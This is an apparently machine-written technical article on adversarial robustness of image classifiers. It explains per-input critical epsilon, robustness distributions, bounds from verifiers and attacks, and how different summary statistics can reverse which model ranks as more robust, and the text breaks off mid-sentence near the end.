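# Per-input adversarial robustness: how the choice of summary can reverse which model looks more robust

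## Why robustness differs from input to input

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to stay correct when someone slightly alters its input to cause a mistake. In most of the research, the model is a classifier, a function that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. The input is usually an image, represented as a vector of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. An adversarial perturbation is a small vector that, when added to the input, changes the classifier's answer from right to wrong, although a person would still give the image its original label.

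Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found such perturbations for every image they tried, on every network they studied. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, described them as "small but intentionally worst-case", and being worst-case matters as much as being small. In a 2013 experiment on handwritten digits, accuracy was still 51% under random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which made the images hardly readable. Perturbations aimed at a particular model, with a standard deviation of about 0.06, reduced that model's accuracy to zero.

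The amount of perturbation needed to change a model's prediction varies from input to input. A model therefore has a separate robustness value for each input, and any single score is a summary of those values. Most of the direct evidence on how the values are distributed comes from image classifiers, many of them small.

### The size of a perturbation

A norm measures the size of a perturbation. The two most common are ℓ2 and ℓ∞. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single number in the vector. For example, the perturbation (0.03, −0.04) has an ℓ2 norm of 0.05 and an ℓ∞ norm of 0.04. An attacker with budget ε may use any perturbation whose norm is at most ε.

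Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to between 0 and 1. One step then equals 1/255, which is why ℓ∞ budgets are multiples of that fraction. At ε = 8/255, the attacker may change every colour value in the image by up to eight steps, about 3% of the full range.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, sets the ℓ∞ budget at 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32 colour images in ten classes, and at 4/255 for ImageNet, which has larger photographs. Its ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5. Budgets in different norms do not convert into one another. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and changing all of them by 8/255 stays within the ℓ∞ budget but produces a perturbation of ℓ2 length 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget.

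Croce and colleagues took their thresholds from earlier literature, reasoning that the true label should not change under any perturbation within the limit. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, complained that they knew of no stated reason for the particular numbers. Both can be right, because the requirement on the label sets only an upper limit on the threshold. When Risse and colleagues measured how close two images of different classes come in ℓ∞ distance, the smallest gap on CIFAR-10 was 0.27, or about 69/255. On a dataset of German traffic signs it was 0.07, about 18/255. A threshold of 8/255 is therefore defensible for CIFAR-10, as are many other values.

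### One classifier, two points

The critical epsilon of an input is the largest perturbation size at which the model's prediction stays correct under every perturbation of that size or smaller. In symbols, for a classifier f and an input x with true label y,

c(x) = the largest ε such that f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

One number per input is enough, because an input that withstands all perturbations up to some size also withstands all those up to any smaller size, so there is a single point at which it stops being safe. Near-synonyms for this quantity include pointwise robustness, adversarial radius and minimum adversarial distortion. Strictly, minimum adversarial distortion is the size of the smallest perturbation that succeeds, while critical epsilon is the largest size that is safe, but the two are almost equal when both are exact.

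For a linear classifier the value has an exact formula. Such a classifier computes a score w·x + b, where w is a vector of weights and b a constant, and answers with one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. The boundary is the line (in higher dimensions, the hyperplane) where the score is zero. Adding δ to the input changes the score by w·δ, so an attacker who wants to reach the boundary needs w·δ to cancel the whole of w·x + b. Hölder's inequality limits how much a perturbation of given size can achieve:

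|w·δ| ≤ ‖δ‖p · ‖w‖q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

No perturbation smaller than |w·x + b| / ‖w‖q can therefore get there, and a suitably chosen one of exactly that size does. Hence

c(x) = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖q

for every input that the classifier gets right. Under the ℓ2 norm q is 2, and the formula gives the familiar perpendicular distance. Under ℓ∞, q is 1 and the divisor is the sum of the absolute weights; the best attack shifts every coordinate by the same amount, each in its most damaging direction. (Exactly on the boundary the score is a tie. Whether a tie counts as an error is a convention with no practical effect on the value.)

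In an example with two-pixel images, the weights are w = (3, 4) and b = −3.5. The weights sum to 7 and have an ℓ2 norm of 5. Both of the following points belong to the positive class.

| Point | Score w·x + b | Critical epsilon, ℓ∞ | Critical epsilon, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = (0.9, 0.9) | 2.8 | 2.8 / 7 = 0.40 (102/255) | 2.8 / 5 = 0.56 |
| B = (0.5, 0.55) | 0.2 | 0.2 / 7 ≈ 0.029 (7.3/255) | 0.2 / 5 = 0.04 |

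Lowering both pixels of A by 0.4 moves it to (0.5, 0.5), where the score is 1.5 + 2 − 3.5 = 0. The classifier is correct on both points but fourteen times more robust on A. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can flip B but not A, and with a budget of 4/255 can flip neither. The average ℓ∞ value for the two points, about 55/255, describes neither of them well.

In this model the weights are the same for every input, so only the numerator, the distance of the score from zero, differs between A and B. For the same reason, changing the norm multiplies every critical epsilon by the same constant, here 1.4 in going from ℓ∞ to ℓ2, and does not change the order of the inputs.

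When the boundary is curved, points that are equally robust in one norm can differ in robustness in another. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) shows this with a parabola as the boundary and a set of points that all lie at ℓ2 distance 1 from it but at different ℓ∞ distances. The boundary of a trained neural network is more complicated than a parabola and runs through thousands of dimensions. No simple formula gives an input's distance to it, so researchers have to search for each distance or bound it.

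### From many values to one curve

Collect the critical epsilon of each input in a test set and the result is the model's robustness distribution. Writing X for an input drawn at random, its cumulative form is

F(ε) = P(c(X) < ε),

the share of inputs whose critical epsilon lies below ε. Robust accuracy at ε is the share that is still correct under every perturbation up to ε, which makes it the complement:

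R(ε) = P(c(X) ≥ ε) = 1 − F(ε).

R plotted against ε is the robust-accuracy curve, which can only fall or stay level as ε grows. These formulas apply when the model classifies every input correctly before any attack. On a full test set, mistakes the model makes without an attack usually count as failures too, so the curve starts at ordinary accuracy instead of 100%.

An invented example with ten inputs shows how the summaries are derived from the robust-accuracy curve. The inputs' critical epsilons, in units of 1/255, are 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 7, 11, 13, 18 and 33. If we draw each as a horizontal bar, with one mark per unit and the longest bar at the bottom, the right-hand edge of the stack is the curve.

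```
share of inputs
100% |#
 90% |##
 80% |###
 70% |#####
 60% |#######
 50% |#######
 40% |###########
 30% |#############
 20% |##################
 10% |#################################
     +----+----+----+----+----+----+----+
     0    5    10   15   20   25   30   35
              ε, in units of 1/255
```

Robust accuracy at a given ε is the height at which the bars end above that point on the horizontal axis. It is 40% at 8/255, because four of the ten inputs have a critical epsilon of 8/255 or more, and 70% at 4/255.

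A quantile runs the other way. Pick a share on the vertical axis and go sideways to the end of the bar. The σ-quantile is the perturbation size below which a share σ of the inputs have their critical epsilon, or

Q(σ) = the largest ε with F(ε) ≤ σ.

For σ = 0.2, the 80% row gives the perturbation size that the other 80% of inputs withstand, which is 3/255. The median is the case σ = 0.5, and the 50% row gives 7/255. *Robustness Margin*, by Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues, shows both readings on a hypothetical distribution. Robust accuracy at ε = 2 is 8%, and the 0.05-quantile, which the paper proposes as a measure of robustness called the robustness margin, is 0.44.

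The mean, E[c(X)], depends on the length of every bar and doesn't correspond to any single point on the curve. The ten bars total 100 marks of 1/255 each, so the mean is 10/255. Only four of the ten inputs reach the mean, and the longest bar accounts for a third of the total.

### Where the idea came from

Szegedy and colleagues were the first to measure adversarial robustness in deep networks. Given an image and a wrong label, they searched for the perturbation of least ℓ2 length that produces this label while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. They could solve this problem only approximately. For each of six models trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, they averaged these lengths and reported the result as the average minimum distortion. More accurate models did not always have higher averages. A linear classifier that got 20% of the test digits wrong had the highest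 average, 0.14, while a network with two hidden layers and a test error of 1.64% had 0.058.

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) defines a classifier's overall robustness as an average. Its robustness "at point x" is the length of the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and its overall robustness is the expected ratio of that length to the length of the image. The attack approximates the network by a linear classifier around the current point, applies the distance formula above, moves the point, and repeats until the label changes.

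The rival approach was to fix ε in advance. The fast attack that Goodfellow and colleagues introduced takes a single step of preset size, so it is natural to score it by the share of inputs that survive. In *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016) recognized that the two approaches summarize different features of the same robustness values. They defined adversarial frequency as the share of inputs with pointwise robustness at or below ε, and adversarial severity as the mean robustness of those inputs alone. A network could have only a few inputs below ε but very low robustness on them, or many inputs just below ε. They judged frequency more important in most cases, and the field also came to favor it.

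By 2020, papers usually reported robust accuracy at a single ε. Risse and colleagues reviewed 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three leading machine-learning conferences of 2019 and 2020. They found that 12 gave results for one ε, five more used at least two, and only the other five examined a wide range. Part of the reason is that a fixed ε requires one yes-or-no check per input, whereas the whole curve requires a search on each, which Risse and colleagues admit takes a great deal of computation for large modern classifiers.

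Security researchers working on spam filters and malware detectors had long plotted accuracy against attack strength. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of that work, calls the plot a security evaluation curve and illustrates it with two hypothetical classifiers. The one that starts out more accurate becomes the less accurate of the two as the attack grows stronger. In 2019, Göpfert and colleagues proposed the robustness curve to replace measures taken at a single point. Their curve plots robust error, so it rises where the robust-accuracy curve falls.

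Robustness distributions came out of neural network verification, a field that builds software to prove that no perturbation up to a given size can change a prediction. The idea appeared in a 2023 workshop paper and then at full length in a journal article by Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025), *Robustness distributions in neural network verification*. They object to robust accuracy partly because someone has to choose ε before knowing what size of perturbation is tolerable. They also object that it loses information, since two networks can have similar robust accuracy at the chosen ε even if many inputs stay robust only slightly beyond ε in one network and far beyond it in the other. Bosman and colleagues therefore compare whole distributions of critical epsilon.

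*Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), a critique of how researchers test attacks, found that some papers report success at a fixed budget while others report the median perturbation size, which makes their results hard to compare. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) still describes accuracy at one fixed budget as the standard evaluation, and argues for replacing it with the full curve.

Can the robustness ranking of two models depend on whether we compare the mean, the median or a low quantile of their critical epsilons, or their accuracy at a fixed ε? If so, when does the ranking change, how often does this happen in trained models, and what should an evaluation report so that readers are not misled?

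## How each input's robustness is measured, and what the distributions look like

Researchers can bound an input's critical epsilon from below by proving that no perturbation up to some size changes the network's answer, and from above by finding an adversarial example, which shows that a perturbation of that size can change it. For all but the smallest networks, the two bounds can be so far apart that they don't determine which of two models is more robust.

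### The lower limit: proof

A complete verifier is a program that takes a network, an input and a size ε and, given enough time and memory, either proves that the prediction stays correct under every perturbation up to ε or finds one that breaks it. The networks usually consist of ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through unchanged and turn negative ones into zero, so each unit is linear on either side of zero. Verification is difficult because, over a whole range of perturbed inputs, the numbers entering many units can be either positive or negative.

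Suppose that a quantity s inside the network ranges from −1 to 1 over the allowed perturbations, and that the correct class leads its rival by

0.1 + ReLU(s + 0.5) − ReLU(s).

The first ReLU term lies between 0 and 1.5 and the second between 0 and 1. If the verifier treats them as independent, its lower bound on the lead is 0.1 + 0 − 1 = −0.9, which doesn't prove that the lead stays positive. But both terms depend on the same s, so the verifier splits the range at zero. For s ≤ 0, the second term is zero and the lead is at least 0.1. For s > 0, both units are active and the lead is 0.1 + (s + 0.5) − s = 0.6. The lead is positive in both cases, which completes the proof.

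This method of splitting and bounding, called branch and bound, underlies both verifiers that Bosman and colleagues used. A network with hundreds of undecided units may need an enormous number of splits. Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete in general, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly.

A verifier checks one ε at a time, so finding the critical epsilon requires a search. For their MNIST networks, Bosman and colleagues used a grid of 200 ε values under the ℓ∞ norm, from 0.001 to 0.399 in steps of 0.002. An ordinary binary search on that grid, for an image whose critical epsilon is 0.064, would go as follows.

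| Query | Size tested | Result | Largest size proved safe | Smallest size broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.199 | adversarial example | none | 0.199 |
| 2 | 0.099 | adversarial example | none | 0.099 |
| 3 | 0.049 | proof | 0.049 | 0.099 |
| 4 | 0.073 | adversarial example | 0.049 | 0.073 |
| 5 | 0.061 | proof | 0.061 | 0.073 |
| 6 | 0.067 | adversarial example | 0.061 | 0.067 |
| 7 | 0.063 | proof | 0.063 | 0.067 |
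| 8 | 0.065 | adversarial example | 0.063 | 0.065 |

Eight queries narrow 200 candidate perturbation sizes to a single step of the grid. Bosman and colleagues record the largest size at which the input is proved robust, 0.063. The verification gap is the distance from that value to the smallest size at which an adversarial example is found, which here is 0.002.

In practice, some queries run out of time or memory. Queries are hardest when ε is close to the critical epsilon, which is where the search always ends. If the queries at 0.065 and 0.067 fail in our example and the one at 0.069 finds an adversarial example, the recorded value is still 0.063, but the gap grows to 0.006.

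Slow queries also delay an ordinary binary search, which needs each answer before it can choose the next size. Bosman and colleagues therefore adapted k-binary search, which runs k queries in parallel. With k = 2, the search begins at about one third and two thirds of the range, here 0.133 and 0.267. An adversarial example found at 0.133 is also within the budget at 0.267, so the program stops the second query. Conversely, a proof of robustness at 0.267 also covers 0.133. When one query finishes without settling the other, the program starts a new one in the middle of the remaining range.

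They compared five values of k on the training images. The averages per image were:

| Parallel queries (k) | Queries | Processor hours | Elapsed hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.7 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 11.8 | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 18.3 | 5.4 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 28.5 | 7.6 | 1.2 |
| 16 | 22.5 | 4.3 | 1.6 |

Even the ordinary search needed more than eight queries on average because some queries failed. Running eight queries at once cut the waiting time by more than half but used nearly three times as much computation. With sixteen at once, the waiting time rose again, which Bosman and colleagues attribute to each query having less memory. The final lower limits were the same regardless of how many queries ran at once.

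These limits are only as reliable as the verifier's code. In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) built networks they could prove robust by mathematics alone, some of which used the same trap as the two ReLU terms above. Testing verifiers on these networks exposed several problems with numerical tolerance and a programming bug in popular tools. Such errors had been hard to detect because the usual benchmarks don't come with independently established answers. When verifiers disagree for numerical reasons, the field's annual competition decides the answer by majority vote.

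Troxell and colleagues also use a method that needs no search over ε. For each wrong class, an optimizer finds the smallest perturbation that makes the class's score equal to the correct class's score. The size of the smallest of these perturbations is the exact radius. Bosman and colleagues preferred a search because it works with any verifier.

### The upper limit: attack

Most attacks follow the gradient, the direction in which small changes to the input most quickly reduce the correct class's lead. Some, such as DeepFool, look for the smallest perturbation that succeeds, while others look for any perturbation that succeeds within a fixed budget. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a fixed-budget attack can also produce a distance for each input if the evaluator runs a separate binary search over the budget for each one.

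Suppose that such a search on our image fails at 0.061 and 0.067 and succeeds at 0.071, which gives an upper limit of 0.071. No adversarial example exists at 0.061, but one does exist at 0.067 and the attack missed it. The attack's output doesn't distinguish the two failures. A better attack might lower the limit to 0.065, but no attack can lower it below 0.064, the true value for this image. Attack errors therefore always make a model look more robust than it is.

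An attack can underperform because it takes too few steps, or because of gradient masking, where a defence makes the gradient useless for guiding the attack without removing the adversarial examples. Carlini and colleagues recommend checking that doubling the number of steps does not raise the success rate, that a larger budget never lowers it, and that an attack with no size limit succeeds on every image. Under the ℓ∞ norm, a budget of 0.5 is enough to turn any image into the same plain grey, which the classifier can assign to only one class. An attack that leaves accuracy above chance at that budget is therefore not working properly.

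In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models, allowing each the same maximum number of passes through the model. They found five programming errors, and different implementations of the same attack gave significantly different results. Many implementations return the last perturbation they tried, which is not always the smallest that worked.

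### Combining attacks on each input

The attack that finds the smallest perturbation on one image may do badly on the next. Cinà and colleagues therefore take, for each image, the smallest successful perturbation that any of their attacks found, and use the resulting curve as the best available estimate. The order of the steps matters, because

mean over inputs of (minimum over attacks) ≤ minimum over attacks of (mean over inputs).

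The left side is the correct one, since an attacker with several methods can use a different one on each input. Carlini and colleagues asked for this per-example reporting in 2019, partly to end comparisons in which one defence does better against one attack and a second defence does better against another.

Averaging first can reverse which model looks more robust. In this invented example with ten images, x marks each image on which the attack succeeds at a fixed ε.

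```
image                 1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8  9  10
model A, attack 1     x  x  x  x  .  .  .  .  .  .
model A, attack 2     .  .  .  .  x  x  x  x  .  .
model B, attack 1     x  x  x  x  x  .  .  .  .  .
model B, attack 2     x  x  x  x  x  .  .  .  .  .
```

Model A has a robust accuracy of 60% against either attack alone, and model B has 50%. But the two attacks break different images on A and the same images on B. If an image counts as robust only when neither attack breaks it, A's robust accuracy falls to 20% and B's stays at 50%.

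A reversal this large is probably rare, since Carlini and colleagues say that the strongest single attack often comes very close to the combined result. But once the attacks have run, combining their results takes almost no extra work.

### What the limits do to a summary

Write L(x) for the largest size proved safe on input x and U(x) for the smallest at which someone has found an adversarial example. Since L(x) ≤ c(x) ≤ U(x) for every input, the same order holds for any mean or quantile of the three. It also gives two robust-accuracy curves with the true one between them:

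P(L(X) ≥ ε) ≤ R(ε) ≤ P(U(X) > ε).

Model A is more robust than model B on these inputs at a given ε if A's lower curve is above B's upper curve. For example, if A's curves are at 62% and 71% at ε = 8/255 and B's are at 48% and 58%, A is more robust because its true value is at least 62% and B's is at most 58%. If B's upper curve were at 65% instead, either model could be more robust.

An attack-based leaderboard compares two upper curves, and that comparison has no such guarantee. It is sound only to the extent that the attacks fall equally short on both models. Comparing two lower curves requires the same assumption about the verifier, and Bosman and colleagues' figures show that this assumption can be badly wrong. They measured one convolutional network architecture on MNIST after three kinds of training. Two were adversarial, meaning that the network trained on adversarial examples, here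 produced by projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes many small steps within a perturbation budget. Adding the average verification gap to the mean lower limit gives the mean upper limit.

| Training | Mean lower limit | Average gap | Mean upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 0.127 | 0.016 | 0.143 |
| PGD, budget 0.1 | 0.133 | 0.053 | 0.186 |
| PGD, budget 0.3 | 0.288 | 0.036 | 0.324 |

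On the test images that the verifier could handle, training with a budget of 0.3 clearly raised the mean. The lower limits for the network trained with a budget of 0.1 and the conventional network differ by only 0.006, and their ranges overlap, so it is unclear which of the two has the higher mean.

Sometimes one of the limits is missing. If an attack fails at every size it tries, its value is censored, meaning we know only that the attack's distance exceeds the largest size tried. Some evaluators then average only the successes, which can mislead in either direction.

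Suppose an attack with a maximum perturbation size of 0.10 succeeds on four of model A's five images, at sizes 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08, and fails on the fifth. On model B it succeeds on all five, at 0.05, 0.05, 0.07, 0.07 and 0.08. The averages over successes are 0.05 for A and 0.064 for B, so B looks more robust. If A's fifth image is truly robust, with a critical epsilon of 0.35, A's mean over all five images is 0.11, and leaving out the failure reversed the ranking. If the attack instead missed an adversarial example at 0.01, A's mean is 0.042, and leaving out the failure made A look more robust than it is.

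The median of A's attack distances is 0.06, no matter how far above 0.10 the fifth distance would have been. In general, the median attack distance has a definite value if fewer than half of the distances are censored in this way, and the σ-quantile does if the censored share is below 1 − σ. Each is still only an upper limit on the true value, though. With the overlooked adversarial example at 0.01, A's true median would be 0.04.

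Missing proofs have the opposite effect. If the verifier solves no query for an image, the only lower limit on that image's robustness is zero. Six such images out of a hundred reduce the proved 0.05-quantile to zero, while the proved median stays above zero until half the images are unsolved. A low quantile is therefore still informative when almost all attacks fail, but only if no more than a few proofs fail.

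### Twelve digit classifiers

The most detailed measurements of whole distributions come from small networks. Bosman and colleagues began with 12 fully connected MNIST networks that are common in verification research. These had between 42,000 and 2.9 million parameters, were all trained without adversarial examples, and had test accuracies from 76% to almost 100%.

For each network, they took the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images, left out any that it misclassified, and ran the search on the 200-size grid with a limit of one hour per query. Of the resulting 2,301 searches, only 61 had a time-out or other failure near the boundary. The searches took 8,132 processor hours with k = 2, or about three and a half hours per image. At that rate, searching all 10,000 MNIST test images for a single network would take one processor core about four years.

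The mean lower limit on test images varied from 0.027 to 0.068 between networks. The distributions tend to have a long right tail, with many images of modest robustness and a few of much higher robustness. Bosman and colleagues compared them with the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest vertical distance between two cumulative curves and rejects the proposed shape if that distance is too large to be chance. At the usual 5% level, the test did not reject a log-normal shape for 11 of the 12 networks.

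That result is only weak evidence that the values are log-normal. With 100 values, the standard test rejects only when the distance exceeds about 1.36/√100, or 13.6 percentage points. A log-normal curve could therefore be wrong about robust accuracy by 13 points at some ε and still pass. Fitting the curve to the same values beforehand makes passing even easier.

When Bosman and colleagues repeated the test for five of the networks with 400 other images, it no longer supported the log-normal shape. They blame the test, which they consider too strict for large samples and for values on a grid. Their point about the grid is fair, because a single step near the peak of their narrowest distribution holds about 5% of the images, and the rejection threshold for 400 values is about 7 percentage points. But a shape that is only roughly right would also pass the test with 100 images and fail it with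 400.

The fit looks worst at the low end. One nine-layer network had a mean of 0.072 and a standard deviation of 0.038 on the training images. A log-normal distribution with those values puts fewer than one image in a million below 0.005, but the lowest proved limit was 0.003, both among the 95 training images and among the 97 test images. Unless time-outs made those two limits too low, a few images are far more fragile for this network than a log-normal distribution would predict. A single image moves the cumulative curve by about one percentage point, so it hardly affects the test, but a low quantile such as the robustness margin depends on these images.

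Bosman and colleagues report that earlier work by Liu and co-authors (2023) found a different shape, an approximately normal distribution, for some MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. The two findings do not directly contradict each other, because Liu and co-authors used different networks and estimated the critical epsilons with an incomplete verifier, which may end without an answer. Together, the findings are a reason not to assume any standard shape before measuring.

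Bosman and colleagues also found no statistically significant difference between the distributions on training and test images for any of the 12 networks. They conclude that measuring the training images is enough to judge a network's overall robustness. But with about 100 images in each set, the two curves must differ by about 19 percentage points to be significantly different. The mean lower limit was smaller on the test images for ten networks and equal for the other two, so a small difference may well exist. However, all 12 networks were measured on the same images, and those test images may have been a little harder.

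### After adversarial training

Adversarial training shifts the distributions far to the right. The least robust of the 12 architectures had a mean lower limit of 0.031 on test images after conventional training. When Bosman and colleagues retrained it on single-step adversarial examples with a budget of 0.2, the mean rose to 0.174. Training it against PGD with a budget of 0.3 raised the mean to 0.268. Robustness improved across the whole range of images, including those that were already robust.

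Adversarial training also made the networks harder to verify. Three queries timed out for the conventionally trained version of this architecture, compared with 209 and 178 for the two adversarially trained versions.

On test images, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejected a log-normal distribution for seven of the eight adversarially trained MNIST networks (four fully connected and four convolutional). Adversarial training cannot fully explain this, because the test also rejected a log-normal distribution for both conventionally trained convolutional networks. The near-log-normal result is therefore specific to fully connected networks conventionally trained on handwritten digits.

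On German traffic signs, the test rejected the log-normal shape for both fully connected networks after conventional training. After adversarial training, it no longer rejected the shape for the smaller network. For the larger network, it still rejected the shape on test images after both kinds of adversarial training, and on training images after one of them. These tests use the proved lower limits, L(x). For the adversarially trained traffic-sign networks, at least two thirds of the images had unresolved queries near the boundary, so the shape of L(x) may differ a good deal from the shape of c(x).

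Adversarial training may give the distribution an unusual shape. It penalizes mistakes on perturbations up to the training ε but doesn't reward robustness beyond it, so critical epsilons may cluster just above that value. Risse and colleagues saw a possible sign of this in attack-based curves computed on full test sets. They had trained their models with both adversarial training and a penalty that pushes decision boundaries away from the training images. On MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing pictures, the training ε was 0.1, and both curves changed slope at about that point. They reported no such bend for traffic signs or CIFAR-10.

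They read the bend as possible overfitting to the threshold. If that is right, robust accuracy at the training ε is an especially poor guide to robust accuracy at a slightly larger ε, and the curves of two models trained with different budgets may well cross. However, the evidence is thin, since it consists only of upper bounds on robustness for two small convolutional networks.

### Colour images and larger networks

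The proofs become much less informative on harder datasets. The following figures from Bosman and colleagues are for test images. An image counts as interrupted if a time-out or memory failure left values between its two limits unresolved, and as unsolved if no query succeeded. The average gap covers solved images only.

| Dataset and network | Training | Interrupted | Unsolved | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
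| MNIST, fully connected | conventional | 19% | 0% | 0.003 |
| MNIST, fully connected | PGD | 31% | 0% | 0.003 |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | conventional | 63% | 0% | 0.010 |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | PGD | 85% | 0% | 0.029 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | conventional | 44% | 30% | 0.008 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | PGD | 30% | 62% | 0.023 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | PGD | 51% | 47% | 0.046 |

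In the last row the average gap is almost 12/255, wider than the 8/255 budget at which researchers usually test CIFAR-10 models. Bosman and colleagues left the CIFAR-10 networks out of their further analysis for this reason. They also declined to replace the unsolved images with easier ones, which would have biased the distribution towards images the verifier handles well. Network size alone does not determine how many images go unsolved. The largest of these networks had 8.4 million parameters, but one with only 123,000 still left 60% of the images unsolved after adversarial training.

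For larger models, recent measurements come from attacks, so they give only upper limits on each input's robustness. *Adversarial Frontiers*, from July 2026, covers CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models and four norms. It runs a large pool of attacks that search for the smallest perturbation, and takes the smallest one found for each image as the reference, the "attack frontier". Running every attack takes many queries (passes through the model), so a selection procedure builds combinations that need fewer. At each step, it gives more queries to the attack that brings the combination's curve closest to the frontier relative to the number of queries used.

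The paper compares these combinations with AutoAttack, the fixed set of four attacks behind the RobustBench ranking, on 13 models that were not used to select the combinations. Under the ℓ2 norm, a combination with 4,000 queries matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of the 13 models, although AutoAttack used up to 7,566 queries. Under ℓ1, the count rose from 8 models with 4,000 queries to all 13 with 12,000. Under ℓ∞, the count reached 10, and AutoAttack came closer to the frontier on the other three.

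The set of attacks that comes closest therefore depends on the model, so a leaderboard that runs one fixed set on every model will overstate some models' robustness more than others'. Taking the minimum over all the attacks reduces that bias by an unknown amount, because the frontier is only the best result from one pool of attacks. An attack outside the pool could lower the frontier further, and no verifier yet provides a lower-bound curve for networks of this size to show how much further.

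## What each summary measures, and when rankings can reverse

Even if we knew every critical epsilon exactly, we would still have to reduce hundreds of values to one number to say which model is more robust. The usual summaries depend on different parts of the robustness distribution. Some of them will rank two models in opposite orders if the models' robust-accuracy curves cross, but none will if one curve is never below the other.

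### Two models, ten images

Suppose that models A and B both classify the same ten images correctly. Their critical epsilons, in units of 1/255 and sorted from lowest to highest, are:

- A: 1, 1, 2, 6, 7, 8, 8, 9, 9, 9
- B: 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 20, 22

In the chart, each letter marks the largest perturbation size at which that model still has the robust accuracy shown on the left.

```
share of inputs
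100% |A B
 90% |A  B
 80% | A B
 70% |    BA
 60% |    B A
 50% |    B  A
 40% |     B A
 30% |     B  A
 20% |        A          B
 10% |        A            B
     +----+----+----+----+----+
     0    5    10   15   20   25
              ε, in units of 1/255
```

Model A has three very fragile images and seven fairly robust ones. Model B has no images as fragile as those three. Two of its images are far more robust than any of A's, but the other eight have critical epsilons between 3 and 6. Which model is more robust depends on the summary. In the formulas, R is robust accuracy, Q is the quantile and c(X) is the critical epsilon of a random input X.

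| Summary | Formula | A | B | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy at 4 | R(4) | 70% | 90% | B |
| Robust accuracy at 7 | R(7) | 60% | 20% | A |
| Robust accuracy at 10 | R(10) | 0% | 20% | B |
| Median | Q(0.5) | 7.5 | 5 | A |
| Second-lowest value | Q(0.1) | 1 | 4 | B |
| Minimum | Q(0) | 1 | 3 | B |
| Mean | E[c(X)] | 6.0 | 8.0 | B |
| Mean capped at 10 | E[min(c(X), 10)] | 6.0 | 5.8 | A |
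| Average of the worst 20% | (1/0.2) ∫₀^0.2 Q(t) dt | 1.0 | 3.5 | B |

(With an even number of images, Q(0.5) is strictly the upper of the two middle values, which is 8 for A. The table follows the common convention of averaging the two.)

### What moves each summary

Robust accuracy at ε changes only when an image's critical epsilon crosses ε. Increasing an image's critical epsilon from 3.9 to 4 raises R(4) by ten points in this example, while increasing it from 4 to 40 leaves R(4) unchanged. A very small change in ε can also change how the models compare. Two of B's images have a critical epsilon of exactly 4, so at any ε slightly above 4, B drops from 90% to 70%, level with A.

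A quantile depends only on the value at one rank. B's second-lowest value would still be 4 if its eight most robust images all became ten times more robust. Quantiles and robust accuracy are two ways of reading the same curve, since

Q(σ) ≥ ε exactly when R(ε) ≥ 1 − σ.

Requiring that at least 95% of images withstand 4/255 is therefore the same as requiring a 0.05-quantile of at least 4/255.

Kielhöfer and colleagues define the robustness margin as the σ-quantile over correctly classified inputs, for a small σ. They suggest σ = 0.05 as a common choice, or less for tasks where fewer errors are acceptable. They argue that σ is easier to choose than ε because it is the share of failures that a user will accept, and practitioners already set such limits routinely. But users must still choose σ, and they acknowledge that the order of two networks may change with it. The margin also needs a reasonable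 number of images, because with fewer than 20 the 0.05-quantile is the minimum.

The minimum depends on a single image. Adding images to a test set can only lower it or leave it unchanged, so minima from test sets of different sizes are not comparable.

An extra unit of robustness on any image raises the mean by the same amount. Raising B's most robust image from 22 to 42 would raise B's mean from 8 to 10, and so would raising all ten images by 2. Kielhöfer and colleagues object that the mean can be a poor guide to individual inputs when the distribution has outliers. For example, only two of B's ten images reach B's mean.

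The mean is also the area under the robust-accuracy curve. To see why, take one image and move ε up from zero. The image counts as robust until ε passes its critical epsilon, so the length of the stretch on which it counts is the critical epsilon itself:

c(x) = ∫₀^∞ 1[c(x) ≥ ε] dε,

where the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. Averaging both sides over the images, and averaging inside the integral on the right, gives

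E[c(X)] = ∫₀^∞ P(c(X) ≥ ε) dε = ∫₀^∞ R(ε) dε.

For model A, the curve's height over successive intervals of length 1 is 100%, 80%, 70%, 70%, 70%, 70%, 60%, 50% and 30%. These add up to 600%, or 6.0, which is both the area under the curve and A's mean. The difference between two models' means is therefore the area between their curves where one is higher, minus the area where the other is higher. B's curve is higher between 1 and 4, by an area of 0.7. A's is higher between 5 and 9, by 1.1, and B's is higher from 9 onwards, by 2.4. B's overall lead of 2.0 comes entirely from perturbations larger than 9, which none of A's images withstand.

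A capped mean stops the area at a chosen size T:

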